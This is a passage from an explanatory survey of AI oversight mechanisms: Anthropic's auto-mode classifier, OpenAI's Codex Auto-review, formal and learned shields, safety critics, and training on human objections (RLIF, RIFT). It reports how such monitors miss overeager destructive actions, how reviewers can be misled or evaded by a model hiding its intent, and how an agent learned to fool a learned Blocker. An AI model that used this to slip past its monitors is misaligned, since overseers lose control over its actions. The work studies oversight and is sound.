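| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The real traffic was 10,000 tool calls by Anthropic employees, and the synthetic leaks were 1,000 generated attempts to send data somewhere it shouldn't go. The second stage can only release actions the filter flagged, so it reduces false alarms but adds misses.

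The 17% is about nine of only 52 real overeager actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The actions came from sessions in which an employee refused something or the problem came to light afterwards, so the set excludes any harm that nobody noticed. Anthropic also tuned the filter on this set, which may make the 6.6% look better than it should.

### Mistaking a vague request for consent

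In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognized that the action was dangerous but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or set of changes offered for others to review), and the agent force-pushes, which overwrites the history of a branch on the server. The request is related to the action but doesn't mention it. In other cases, the user had approved something similar earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new action. Anthropic tried rewording the prompt, but every change it tried did more harm than good.

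People delegate work so they don't have to name every step. A user who says "get the tests passing" presumably accepts that the agent will edit files they haven't listed, so a classifier that required explicit permission for everything would be useless. But if it treated any related request as permission, it would let the agent delete the remote branches. Auto mode therefore requires specific permission only when an action matches one of the rules about danger.

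Anthropic's configuration guide now sets out how specific the permission must be. Users cannot override some rules. To override the others, the user's message must directly describe the action the agent is about to take. For example, "force-push this branch" authorises a force-push, but "clean up the repo" doesn't. According to the current documentation on permission modes, even "you can force-push" is not enough, because it doesn't specify the branch. An approval normally covers one action. A prohibition such as "don't push" stays in force until the user lifts it, but it can disappear if the software drops the message when condensing a long conversation.

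Sharper definitions don't guarantee that the model will apply them. The launch prompt already defined anything the agent chose on its own as unauthorised, and the classifier still missed about nine of the 52 actions.

### OpenAI's Auto-review

OpenAI released a similar system for its coding agent, Codex, in April 2026. Codex normally works in a *sandbox*, a restricted environment where it can read files and edit certain folders but can't reach the network (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026, *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*). When Codex needs to do something outside the sandbox, a second agent decides whether to allow it. At launch this reviewer ran on GPT-5.4 Thinking.

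In an illustrative snapshot of 10,000 actions within OpenAI, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox and the reviewer examined the other 720. It approved 713 and denied seven. After four of the denials, Codex continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. Manual approval would have interrupted users 720 times instead of three. The snapshot doesn't include the number of mistaken approvals, so it is evidence about convenience but not about safety.

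To measure safety, Trębacz and colleagues used partly or wholly synthetic test cases, since ordinary traffic contains few dangerous actions. The reviewer denied 90.3% of the overeager actions, which included unintended data transfers, weakened security and irreversible operations. It missed the other 9.7%, compared with 17% for auto mode. But these figures don't show which system is safer, because Anthropic's cases were real while OpenAI's were at least partly synthetic, and auto mode missed far fewer synthetic cases than real ones.

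The reviewer denied 99.3% of attacks that tried to make Codex run remote code, steal secrets or upload data. It denied 90.2% when the test also included destructive deletions and tampering with data. Trębacz and colleagues say the reviewer mostly let these extra cases through because they weren't serious enough to deny, and that researchers often agreed. That may well be right, but it means the score depends on what the researchers think an overseer should tolerate.

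The reviewer gets more information than auto mode's classifier. According to OpenAI's documentation, it receives the agent's visible messages and relevant command results, though not its hidden reasoning, and it can run its own read-only checks. For the branch clean-up, it could look up whether any of the branches had another copy. But the agent can also try to justify its actions to the reviewer, which Anthropic deliberately prevented with its classifier.

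Trębacz and colleagues warn that Auto-review is not a security guarantee. In their adversarial tests, it could be misled into approving commands the user hadn't approved. They also say it isn't designed to protect against a model that hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look harmless, or do damage inside the sandbox, which the reviewer doesn't check.

### Changes since launch

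Both systems have changed enough that the launch figures are only a rough guide to the current versions. Auto mode's classifier now runs on Claude Sonnet 5 by default, according to Anthropic's documentation. It also receives the project's standing instructions to the agent. The software checks for unsaved work in Git before a command that could discard it, and passes the result to the classifier. In August, Anthropic described absolute bans on sending code or secrets outside, and checks on whether a push goes to a public or private destination.

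Some changes give the agent more freedom. The launch rules blocked pushing directly to a project's main branch, but auto mode now allows it unless the content breaks another rule. At launch, a run with no human to consult ended after repeated denials. The software still blocks the actions but now lets the agent continue, which gives it more chances to find something the classifier misses. The agent also learns less from most denials, which usually give only the name of the rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", instead of a written explanation.

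OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review around the start of August, as Anthropic noted in its comparison of the two products. OpenAI also announced in its release notes that it would remove GPT-5.4 from Codex on August 31 for anyone signed in with a ChatGPT account. The 90.3% figure may therefore apply to a reviewer that most users no longer have.

### How rare danger changes the numbers

The number of mistakes depends on the error rates and also on the *base rate*, the share of actions that are dangerous in the first place. Suppose that 10 of every 10,000 actions reaching auto mode's classifier are dangerous. This base rate is an assumption, chosen for illustration. With the launch error rates, the results would be roughly as follows:

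| | Dangerous actions missed | Acceptable actions blocked |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 10 | 0 |
| Both stages | 1.7 | 40 |
| Fast filter alone | 0.7 | 850 |

With both stages, the classifier blocks about 48 actions, of which eight are dangerous. Five out of six blocks are therefore mistakes, even though the false-positive rate is 0.4%. With the filter alone, about 99 in 100 blocks are mistakes. On a test set in which half the actions were dangerous, about 92% of the same filter's blocks would be correct. A developer who saw only that test would greatly underestimate the share of mistaken blocks that users would experience.

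### Setting the threshold

The right balance depends on how much worse a miss is than a false block. Let *p* be the probability that an action is objectionable, *M* the cost of letting an objectionable action through, and *B* the cost of blocking an acceptable one. Allowing the action costs *pM* on average, and blocking it costs (1 − *p*)*B*. Blocking is therefore the cheaper choice when

*p* > *B* / (*M* + *B*)

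*When Policies Change Probabilities* (Kudum, Corbett and colleagues, 2026) applies this standard rule to models that review code. If the two mistakes are equally bad, the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is ten times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 0.091. A reviewer that estimates a 20% chance of trouble should accept the code in the first case and reject it in the second, but its estimate should be the same in both.

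The rule also shows when auto mode's second stage is worth having. In the example, the filter flags about 810 actions that the second stage then releases, and about one of them is dangerous. For these actions, *p* is about 0.0013, so blocking them all is worthwhile only if a miss is at least 780 times as bad as a false block. For the 48 actions that both stages block, *p* is about 0.17, so blocking them is worthwhile if a miss is at least five times as bad. If a miss is between five and 780 times as bad, using both stages is the best of the three options. If dangerous actions were ten times as common as assumed, the upper limit would fall from 780 to about 77.

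A ratio of 780 is plausible, because a false block in auto mode often leads only to a retry. If the retry wastes 30 seconds and a miss destroys a colleague's eight-hour day of work, the ratio is 960, and the filter alone is slightly better. But the filter alone would block about one action in twelve. Some sessions would then have three denials in a row, which would bring back the prompts that auto mode was meant to remove, so a false block would waste more than 30 seconds on average.

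### Why the probabilities need to be accurate

The threshold rule works only if the predictor is *calibrated*, which means that about 10% of the actions it rates at 0.1 are objectionable, and likewise for other values. Suppose a miss is ten times as bad as a false block, so the rule blocks actions rated above 0.091. If the predictor gives 0.05 to a group of actions of which 15% are objectionable, the rule lets them all through, even though the developer should block them.

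A predictor trained on permission clicks can be well calibrated for the chance of an objection, but *p* has to be the chance of disapproval. At a ratio of ten to one, the developer would block a plainly dangerous command at the 0.14 from the earlier example, but not at the 0.05 that applies late in a session, even though the command would do the same damage.

It may also help to leave out of the model's prompt how bad each kind of error is. Kudum and colleagues gave four AI reviewers 720 code changes, half of which had failed their tests, and asked for the probability of failure. When the researchers told the reviewers that accepting a bad change was ten times as bad as rejecting a good one, instead of equally bad, and gave the matching threshold, the estimates moved by 13.6 to 16.9 percentage points on average. Much of this was noise, since the estimates also moved when the researchers repeated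 the same prompt. Changing the prompt added 2 to 7 points to that movement, a clear effect for three of the four reviewers. One reviewer often gave the threshold itself as its estimate, in 37 of 80 cases when the prompt contained that number and never when it didn't.

At the ten-to-one penalty, all four reviewers did worse than if they had rejected every change. The results improved when the researchers took the estimates from the equal-penalty prompt and applied the threshold in ordinary code. But this method accepted at most about 2% of the changes, and no reviewer did better than rejecting everything. Separating the estimate from the decision removed one source of error, but the estimates were still not accurate enough to be useful at that penalty.

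Auto mode's filter combines the prediction and the threshold, because its prompt tells it to err on the side of blocking and it outputs only a yes or no. Anthropic can still measure the resulting error rates. But a company that weighs wrongly blocked and wrongly allowed actions differently has to rewrite the rules and measure again, because there is no number to adjust.

If the predictor returns a usable score, the agent can also ask the user when the score is neither high nor low. When Wu, Yang and colleagues let their model answer only if it was very confident, its accuracy rose from 85.1% to 94.4%, but it answered 26% of the requests and left the rest to the user. Asking is worthwhile only if the person is likely to catch what the model can't, so a developer who plans to send doubtful cases to a person should also measure that person's miss rate.

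## Blocking or replacing the action

A predictor with a threshold gives a yes or no for each proposed action. A shield uses that answer to control what happens next, by repeating four steps:

1. The agent proposes an action.
2. The shield checks the action against the current state.
3. If the action passes, the shield runs it unchanged. If not, the shield runs a safe substitute or makes the agent choose again.
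4. The environment changes, and the agent proposes its next action.

Doing nothing is nearly always a safe substitute for a blocked action in Git, but not in a car approaching a bend, so someone has to work out beforehand what the shield should do instead. Auto mode avoids this problem by refusing the action and leaving the agent to find another.

A developer can compute the check in step 2 from written rules and a model of the environment, and a shield built this way can have a mathematical guarantee. A classifier trained on human vetoes can also perform the check, and it can cover objections that nobody has managed to write down.

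### Shields computed from a specification

*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) computes a shield from a specification and a simplified model of how the environment can respond to each action. The specification is in temporal logic, a formal language for statements such as "the tank never overflows" or "once the valve opens, it stays open for three seconds".

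Their running example is a hot-water tank that holds up to 100 litres. Each second, up to one litre flows out, and between one and two litres flow in if the valve is open. To limit wear, the valve must stay open or closed for at least three seconds after each change. If an agent learning to save energy opens the valve at 97 litres, the level after one second is at most 99, so a shield that checked only one second ahead would allow it. But the valve then has to stay open for two more seconds, and the tank may overflow. The computed shield blocks the agent from opening the valve above 93 litres, because three seconds at two litres per second can add six litres.

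To find such limits, the algorithm treats the problem as a game against the environment, which picks the worst outcome the model allows. The algorithm identifies every state from which some choice of actions avoids a violation forever, whatever the environment does. The shield then allows only actions that lead to one of these states. For the tank, the game has 602 states, and computing the shield took less than a second.

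Alshiekh and colleagues prove that such a shield never lets the agent violate the specification, and that it blocks an action only if, according to the model, the action could lead to a violation. Both guarantees hold from the start of training, however bad the agent is, provided the real environment never does anything the model rules out. The model can be coarse. The tank model, for example, leaves out the energy use that the agent is trying to learn about. But if the pipe ever delivered three litres in a second, which the model rules out, the guarantees would no longer hold.

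Alshiekh and colleagues call the need for a model the main downside of their approach, but argue that a model is unavoidable when the safety of an action depends on the state. The tool in *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) generates the model automatically for small simulated grid worlds. A company's servers and the people who use them are much harder to model.

The shield can act before the agent chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterward, by checking the chosen action and replacing it only if it is unsafe. The agent can also submit a ranked list of actions, and the shield takes the first safe one. A shield that acts after the choice works even with an already trained agent that has no information about the shield. It also suits agents that write shell commands, since nobody can list all the safe commands in advance.

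When an agent has a fixed set of tools, a shield can act before the agent chooses one. *MENTOR* (2026) describes such a shield for language-model agents. One of its example rules requires the agent to check the distance before booking a trip. Until the agent has done so, the shield treats the booking tools as unsafe and adjusts the model's probabilities as the model writes a tool's name. The shield checks rules deterministically, but another language model must first convert the user's request and the tools' free-text results into structured events. If that model mislabels an event, the shield checks its rules against incorrect information.

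In a driving simulation by Alshiekh and colleagues, the shielded agent never hit a wall, while an unshielded one was still crashing at the end of training. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, their shield made the agent surface before its oxygen ran out, without affecting its score. The agent played from screen images, but the shield took the oxygen level and depth directly from the game simulator, so a shield for a real submarine would need reliable sensors.

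For the branch clean-up, a shield could enforce the rule "never remove the last copy of a branch". It would need a model of where every copy is and what each Git command does to it. The shield would then block a destructive mirror push as reliably as an explicit deletion, which a predictor trained on past refusals might not do. But a model of Git doesn't include whether a colleague still relies on the shared copy of a branch, so the shield would allow that copy to be deleted if another existed elsewhere. The shield guarantees only that the agent follows the specified rule, and an overseer may disapprove of many actions that the rule allows.

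### Allowing a small risk

A shield that blocks every action with any chance of causing harm may leave the agent with almost nothing to do. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, therefore compare each action with the safest one available. Their shield allows an action *a* if

δ × risk(*a*) ≤ risk(safest action)

The risk of an action is the probability of eventual harm if the agent acts as safely as possible afterward. The developer sets how strict the shield is by choosing a number δ between 0 and 1. At 0 the shield blocks nothing, and at 1 it allows only the safest actions. If δ is 0.5 and the safest action carries a 1% risk, the shield allows actions with a risk of up to 2%. In *Pac-Man* and a simulated warehouse, agents with this shield violated the safety rules less often and needed far fewer practice runs to learn.

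The shield makes this comparison one step at a time, but small risks add up. Heck, Macák and colleagues (*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, 2026) point out that such a shield doesn't keep the overall probability of harm below any particular level. They also prove that no shield can enforce a limit on overall risk without interfering with at least one agent that already respects the limit.

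Their proof uses an example like this one. A coin toss sends an agent into one of two rooms, each with a lever that always causes an accident when pulled, and the overseer accepts an accident probability of at most 0.5. An agent that would pull only one of the levers, whichever it is, is just within the limit, but an agent that would pull both is certain to cause an accident. The shield observes what an agent does in one room but never what it would have done in the other, so it can't tell these agents apart. To enforce the limit, it has to block at least one lever, which interferes with an agent that was within the limit. Heck and colleagues propose shields that keep the guarantee, accept some of this interference, and can become less restrictive as they process more recorded histories.

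Even these shields require known probabilities. Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, estimate the probabilities while the agent trains, starting only from a map of which states can follow which. In one of their simulations, the agent earns rewards by visiting checkpoints near a gravity well that can drag it in:

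| | Average reward | Unsafe runs |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty for crashing, no shield | 30.35 | 99.2% |
| Shield with learned probabilities | 8.27 | 3.9% |
| Shield with true probabilities | 19.86 | 4.5% |

The learned shield was about as safe as the one computed from the true probabilities, but its agent earned less than half the reward, probably because the learned shield uses worst-case risk estimates for actions with little data. In an aircraft simulation, this caution also kept the agent on an imperfect route, because the shield had more data on that route than on alternatives that may have been safer. The unshielded agent at the gravity well received a large penalty for each crash, but its more frequent rewards outweighed the penalties.

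### Learning the check from human vetoes

In 2017, Saunders and colleagues used three Atari games to test whether a classifier trained on human vetoes could replace a specification. The catastrophes to avoid were entering a forbidden zone in *Pong*, shooting the player's own defensive barriers in *Space Invaders*, and losing a life on the first level of *Road Runner*.

A human watched every frame of the slowed-down game for 4.5 hours, blocking catastrophic actions and substituting safe ones. The researchers then trained an image classifier, called the Blocker, to predict from the screen and the proposed action whether the human would have intervened. At first they set the threshold so low that the Blocker stopped many harmless actions, then they raised it until the agent could learn the game. The Blocker then took over from the human for 12 to 24 hours of play at full speed.

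The Blocker handled blocked actions with a fixed rule for each game and didn't learn how to choose substitutes. In *Pong* it always moved the paddle up, and in *Space Invaders* it kept the agent's movement but removed the shot. In *Road Runner* it made the agent choose again, and it never blocked the action it rated least dangerous, so at least one action was always allowed.

The agents caused no catastrophes in *Pong* or *Space Invaders*, compared with more than ten thousand in each game without oversight, and they still played well. The *Pong* Blocker also kept several other agents out of the forbidden zone, including one that the researchers had trained to seek it out. In *Road Runner*, deaths fell fiftyfold, from 0.005 to 0.0001 per frame, but that is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

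In *Space Invaders*, blocking the agent interfered with collecting labels. After the human stopped it from shooting the left barrier, the agent stayed at the left edge of the screen and never went under the other barriers. The researchers estimated that it would take 70 hours to collect examples of shots at those barriers, so they started some games with the agent in the centre or on the right.

The *Road Runner* result came from a second attempt. The first Blocker failed after 16 million frames, when the agent learned to die in the corner of the screen. Training reinforced these deaths because they earned extra points. The death rate had jumped a few times before, but the agent's score fell each time, so training didn't reinforce the behavior behind those jumps. Saunders and colleagues describe this process as a random search for examples that fool the Blocker.

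After the researchers corrected the labels, the death rate fell from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame, so bad labels had caused much of the failure. But the corrected Blocker still missed some deaths, and with more training the agent might have found another one that increased its reward.

In 2019, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues tried to train a better Blocker with fewer labels in *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*. They collected the labels while an agent planned its moves with a learned model of the environment, which they thought gave the Blocker a better range of examples. In a small island game where entering the water was catastrophic, a Blocker trained on 1,000 labelled steps caught every bad action in the test set, while one trained on an ordinary agent's behaviour caught 96%. Even so, their agent entered the water 22 times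 during training with a Blocker in place, compared with 100 times without one. The test set presumably didn't cover everything the agent did later.

### Why the penalty alone didn't stop the catastrophes

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with the penalty but without the Blocker, so nothing prevented catastrophes once the human stopped watching. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but the rate never appeared to approach zero. In *Pong* and *Road Runner*, the penalty for a single catastrophe exceeded the most an agent could earn in a whole game, so a few penalties should have been enough to teach the agents to stop. The penalty was smaller in *Space Invaders* because the learning algorithm capped rewards.

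For *Pong*, the researchers traced the problem to *catastrophic forgetting*, in which a neural network loses something it has learned while learning something else. Once the agent avoids the forbidden zone, its recent experience contains no examples of the penalty. Further training to improve the rest of its play changes the same network and can undo the avoidance. The agent then enters the zone, receives the penalty and learns to avoid the zone again. Even after one agent had mastered the game, its probability of taking a catastrophic action kept varying between one in a billion and 0.3.

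To test this explanation, the researchers counted how many catastrophes per game a *Pong* agent attempted while the Blocker was stopping them:

| | Agent still learning | Learning switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Chooses actions at random, according to its policy | 0.012 | 0.003 |
| Always takes its most probable action | 0.079 | 0 |

Removing the randomness didn't help while the agent was still learning, but stopping the learning did. A coding agent whose network stays fixed after release is more like the agents in the right-hand column, so it shouldn't forget in this way from one task to the next. A developer who continues to train it would have to keep the shield in place or keep reminding the agent of old mistakes. *Look Before You Leap* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2021) does both. Xu, Liu and colleagues store dangerous experiences separately from safe ones for training, and report that this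 reduced catastrophes even when their shield was otherwise ineffective.

### Harm that must be averted early

Saunders and colleagues chose catastrophes that the agent could avoid at the last moment. In *Pong*, the agent often can't avoid losing a point that late, because it may have made the decisive mistake hundreds of frames before it misses the ball.

A coding agent could create a similar problem. Suppose it schedules a job that makes the server match the user's machine every midnight, and later deletes the old branches from that machine. At midnight the job removes the shared branches from the server. The agent proposes nothing at that moment, so the shield has no action to block. The shield would have had to block either the scheduling or the local deletion, and each might look harmless on its own.

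A shield may not work at all if its lookahead is too short. In another simulation by Brorholt and colleagues, the agent chooses between two roads and must then follow its choice for 100 steps. One road is safe, while the other gives a higher reward but may lead to an accident. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield allowed the dangerous road and 40.1% of runs were unsafe, the same as with no shield. With a lookahead of 100 steps, no runs were unsafe. A longer lookahead can also make the shield more restrictive. In the gravity well simulation, extending the lookahead from 6 to 100 steps reduced unsafe runs from 47% to 4%, but it also reduced the average reward from 24.6 to 8.3.

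### Safety critics and recovery policies

A *safety critic* is a model that estimates the danger ahead as a single number, so the shield doesn't have to trace every possible future. For a state *s* and an action *a*, the number is

*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s*, *a*) = E[*c*<sub>0</sub> + γ*c*<sub>1</sub> + γ²*c*<sub>2</sub> + …]

Here *c*<sub>*t*</sub> is 1 if the state *t* steps from now is harmful and 0 otherwise, and the run ends at the first harmful state. E is the average over everything that might happen if the agent takes the action and then follows its current policy. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and gives distant harm less weight. If γ is 1, the result is the probability of ever reaching a harmful state.

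The same quantity satisfies a recursive equation:

*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s*, *a*) = *c* + (1 − *c*) γ E[*Q*<sub>risk</sub>(*s′*, *a′*)]

In this equation, *c* is 1 if the current state is harmful, and *s′* and *a′* are the next state and action. The value is 1 in a harmful state and γ times the expected value at the next step in any other state. Training moves the critic's estimate for each recorded step towards the right-hand side of the equation, so high values spread backwards from the harm to the actions that led to it.

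Suppose that if the agent deletes the local branches, the shared ones will certainly be lost later, and that γ is 0.9. If the loss is three steps away, the deletion gets a value of 0.9³, or about 0.73. If the loss is 30 steps away, the value is only about 0.04, and a shield with a threshold of 0.1 would allow the deletion. A developer who chooses a threshold based on how bad misses and false blocks are therefore can't apply it directly to a discounted value, because the threshold is meant for a true probability.

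*Recovery RL* (Thananjeyan, Balakrishna et al., 2020) uses a safety critic to switch between two policies. The task policy pursues the reward and proposes an action, which goes ahead if the critic's value for it is at or below a threshold. Otherwise, a recovery policy chooses the action. The recovery policy learns to lower the critic's value, so it can steer the agent back to safety over several steps, and the task policy then resumes control.

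Both the critic and the recovery policy first learn from recorded examples of harm. The researchers produced some of these by steering an agent towards the nearest obstacle. In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a block without toppling its neighbours. The method worked well with as few as 1,000 recorded steps, but much worse without this initial training.

Thananjeyan and colleagues compared Recovery RL with alternatives that train a single policy for both reward and safety, including one that simply penalises violations. Recovery RL's ratio of successes to violations was 2 to 20 times that of the next-best method in six simulated tasks, and three times as high on a physical robot. In most tasks, the recovery policy was already in control when a violation occurred. This suggests that the critic usually detected the danger but the recovery policy couldn't avoid it, perhaps because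 it took over too late. Thananjeyan and colleagues note that the system could call a human instead, though this would help only if there were still time to act.

A safety critic predicts harm rather than objections, but an overseer can label which states are harmful. Xu and colleagues use such labels and look ahead with a learned model of the environment. Their labellers mark only the harm itself, such as a puck touching an obstacle, and don't have to foresee it. Each label took about a tenth of a second, and each task took three to five hours to label. Before each action, the model predicts the next several steps under the agent's current policy, and a group of Blockers estimates the chance of a catastrophe at each step. If the highest estimate exceeds a threshold, a planner uses the same model to find a safer action.

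Xu and colleagues tested the method on two versions of a task that differed only in how quickly the puck could stop. When it could stop in one step, a Blocker without lookahead was enough. When stopping from full speed took about 13 steps, that Blocker failed, while the version with lookahead prevented almost every catastrophe. Lookahead is the most likely explanation for the difference because both systems had the same Blocker and planner, although the systems also differed in their penalties and in how they explored. Once the lookahead was long enough, extending it helped little, but the researchers acknowledge that a developer has to understand the task to choose the length.

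### Newer learned shields

Recent work in robotics applies these ideas to camera images. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a *latent safety filter*, which combines a function that measures how close the robot is to unavoidable failure with a policy that steers it away. Both use a compressed description of the images, called the latent state, and are trained on futures generated by a *world model*, a neural network that predicts how this state will change. The filter therefore does not need a formal specification or a hand-built model, but errors in the world model carry over to it.

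*When World Models Lie* (2026) proposes a filter that adjusts to such errors. It tracks how far the world model's recent predictions differed from what the robot observed and judges each action by the worst case within that margin, so it becomes more cautious after the model has been wrong.

The latent state can also leave out the hazard. One test in *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) required a robot to lift a pan off a hotplate before the wax in it overheated. An ordinary camera doesn't measure temperature, so the researchers trained one filter on camera images alone and another on camera and infrared images. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) explains that if missing information leaves a filter unable to distinguish a safe action from a dangerous one, setting it to let very few failures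 through will make it refuse the safe action too.

The same limit applies to a predictor that receives only the text of a Git command. A mirror push is destructive if the server has branches that the user's machine lacks and harmless otherwise, but the command can be identical in both cases. The predictor has to block both or allow both, wherever the developer sets the threshold.

For software, the shield can often get the missing information by trying the action on a copy. *SiLR* (2026) describes such a shield for language-model agents that operate a power grid. The shield simulates each proposed tool call only one step ahead and examines the resulting violations separately for each part of the network. A one-step simulation would catch the mirror push, because running it on a disposable copy of the server would show the shared branches disappearing. It wouldn't catch the midnight job, because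 scheduling the job doesn't change any branches.

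## Training the agent on the predicted objection

To change the agent and not just block its actions, a developer can use objections as a penalty in training. The simplest version gives a reward of −1 for a step that provokes an objection and 0 for every other step. In *RLIF*, Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023) trained robots on this signal, with no separate reward for doing the task.

The training signal can come from a person or a predictor. If each objection earns a reward of −1 and an overseer objects to an action nine times in ten, the action earns −0.9 on average. A calibrated predictor gives the objection a 90% chance, so the training program can subtract 0.9 every time, and the agent gets the same average signal without anyone watching. Any error in the prediction becomes an error in the reward, which the agent may learn to exploit.

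### Objections as the only reward

Luo and colleagues argue that it is often easier to notice a mistake than to correct it well. Their example is a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A car trained to copy the driver learns to brake hard at the last moment, while one trained to avoid the intervention has an incentive not to get so close.

They tested this mostly with simulated overseers, whose skill at the task was separate from their judgement of when to step in. These overseers intervened 95% of the time when their own action was better than the agent's by some margin, and 5% of the time otherwise. For comparison, other overseers intervened at random. The researchers also trained agents with HG-DAgger, a method that copies the overseer's corrections. A score of 100 matches a strong reference policy:

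| Task, and the overseer's own score | RLIF, well-timed interventions | RLIF, random interventions | Copying corrections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Turning a pen, about 90 | 88 | 43 | 73 |
| Turning a pen, about 10 | 64 | 28 | 29 |
| Walking, about 20 | 103 | 19 | 12 |
| Hopping, about 15 | 108 | 75 | 25 |

An agent can therefore far outperform its overseer if the overseer's objections are well timed. On a physical robot with a human operator, RLIF took about 20 minutes to learn to fit a peg into a tight hole, and it succeeded every time. It also learned to unfold a cloth and succeeded 95% of the time.

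Luo and colleagues also prove a bound on how far the trained agent can fall short of the best possible policy. The bound is the sum of two terms. The first is the shortfall of the overseer's own policy or of the policy they judge by, whichever is smaller. The second is δε/(1 − γ), where δ is how much worse the agent's action must be than the overseer's before the overseer steps in, ε measures how often the agent departs from those two policies, and γ is the discount factor. When γ is 0.99, δε is multiplied by 100, so the bound is loose if the overseer tolerates actions much worse than their own.

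Real people may not time their objections this well. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that people step in when progress stalls. If someone takes over after ten unproductive steps, a penalty on the tenth may punish an action no worse than the other nine. The researchers had four participants supervise six learning methods on two simulated tasks, and RLIF failed to learn either task within the 8,000 or 12,000 steps allowed. A method that used the task reward also failed, which suggests that the short training was part of the problem.

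### Why avoiding objections leaves so much open

A policy that never provokes an objection gets the best possible score under this reward, whether or not it does anything useful. Pronovost and colleagues describe the problem mathematically. They write φ(*s*, *a*) for the probability that the overseer objects to action *a* in state *s*. They also define a *visitation distribution*, which measures how much of its time a policy π spends on each combination of state and action:

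*d*(*s*, *a*) = (1 − γ) Σ<sub>*t*</sub> γ<sup>*t*</sup> P(state *s* and action *a* at step *t*)

The factor 1 − γ makes all the shares add up to 1. The expected objection is the sum of *d*(*s*, *a*) × φ(*s*, *a*) over all combinations of *s* and *a*. If a coding agent spends 2% of its discounted time on deletions with a 0.9 chance of an objection, and the overseer never objects to anything else, the expected objection is 0.018.

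The possible visitation distributions form a many-sided solid, and policies with equal expected objection lie on a plane through it. Minimising the objection means shifting this plane towards lower objection until it only touches the solid's surface. If it touches at a single corner, only one visitation distribution is best. It may instead touch a whole face, which Pronovost and colleagues call the minimal-intervention face, and then every policy on that face has the same score.

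The size of the face depends on what the overseer objects to. Only the best policy remains if they object to every departure from it, while nearly every policy remains if they object only to one bad action in one state. Size matters only if the remaining policies differ in value, so Pronovost and colleagues measure the *informativeness* of the objections by the largest gap in true reward between any two policies on the face. A small gap means the objections are informative, because an agent that avoids them must do nearly as well as the best policy on the face.

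An action can also drop out of the set because it leads to a state where an objection is unavoidable, even if the action itself draws no objection. So the penalty could in principle teach an agent not to schedule the midnight job that deletes shared branches, provided somebody objects when the branches disappear and the agent's training connects that objection to the decision to schedule the job.

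### Choosing among the policies that remain

Reinforcement learning programs often add an *entropy bonus*, which rewards the agent for spreading its choices evenly so that it keeps exploring. Pronovost and colleagues prove that if some policy avoids all objections and the bonus is very small, RLIF amounts to ruling out the objectionable behaviour and then maximising entropy with a task reward of zero, so the agent has no reason to prefer good work to harmless idling.

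Their remedy, Residual Intervention Fine-Tuning (RIFT), starts from a *prior policy* that already knows something about the task, for example because it has learned from demonstrations. RIFT replaces the entropy bonus with a *KL penalty*, a training term that charges the policy for moving away from a reference policy, here the prior. At each step the agent receives

−φ(*s*, *a*) − ω × KL(policy, prior)

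KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and ω sets the strength of the penalty.

An invented task with a single step makes the difference concrete. The agent can finish the job, which is worth 10, idle, which is worth 0, or rush and break something, which is worth −100. The overseer always objects to rushing and never to the other two, and the agent doesn't know the true values. If the entropy bonus or the KL penalty is very weak, the results are:

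| Policy | Finish | Idle | Rush | Average true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The prior, before training | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.3 | −24 |
| Avoid objections, with an entropy bonus | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 5 |
| Avoid objections, staying close to the prior | 6/7 | 1/7 | 0 | about 8.6 |

The last row comes from removing the option to rush and dividing the prior's other two probabilities by their sum, 0.7. Both methods remove the disaster, but only the second keeps finishing more likely than idling, as it was in the prior. In this example the informativeness gap is 10, the difference between always finishing and always idling. If the overseer objected to idling too, the gap would be zero and the agent would always finish under both methods.

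The prior can also make the result worse. If the prior had put 0.1 on finishing and 0.6 on idling, staying close to it would give an average value of about 1.4, which is less than the even split gives. Pronovost and colleagues prove that whenever more than one visitation distribution remains, no fixed rule for choosing among them is best for every possible true reward. They also built a prior by training a policy only to avoid interventions. That policy succeeded in nearly half its attempts, and RIFT barely improved on it because the prior contained no information beyond the objections.

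The strength of the KL penalty, ω, also affects how often the agent rushes. In a one-step task, the trained policy gives each action a probability proportional to its prior probability times exp(−φ/ω). The agent rushes about once in 50,000 tries when ω is 0.1, but about once in seven when ω is 1, and the average value drops to −6.2. Pronovost and colleagues found in their own simulations that ω could vary by a factor of ten or more with little loss.

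If a developer has another measure of the task, such as whether the old local branches are gone, they can add it to the reward. This also gives the agent less reason to do nothing. The prior is most useful for the parts of the task that nobody has found a way to score.

### How RIFT performed in simulation

Pronovost and colleagues tested both methods on simulated landers, walkers and runners. The overseer was always a program. In most tests it used a policy trained on the true reward and stopped the agent whenever the agent's action was worse than the best one by more than a threshold. On the lander, they tried thresholds of 5, 3 and 1, from the most tolerant overseer to the strictest. RLIF did well when the overseer was strict and much worse when it was tolerant. RIFT improved on its prior across the range, and its advantage was largest with a tolerant overseer and a good prior.

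When the overseer objected only to fast descents near the ground, the RLIF agent stayed in the air, while the RIFT agent landed. In another version, the overseer objected even to descents the expert policy would have made. RIFT agents still landed, but they came down more slowly than the expert or the prior and sometimes circled back for a second attempt. But when the objections depended only on the lander's horizontal behaviour, some RIFT agents crashed into the ground, something the overseer had never objected to.

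The researchers then made the overseer unreliable. The table gives success rates on the lander:

| Type of error | RLIF | RIFT |
|---|---|---|
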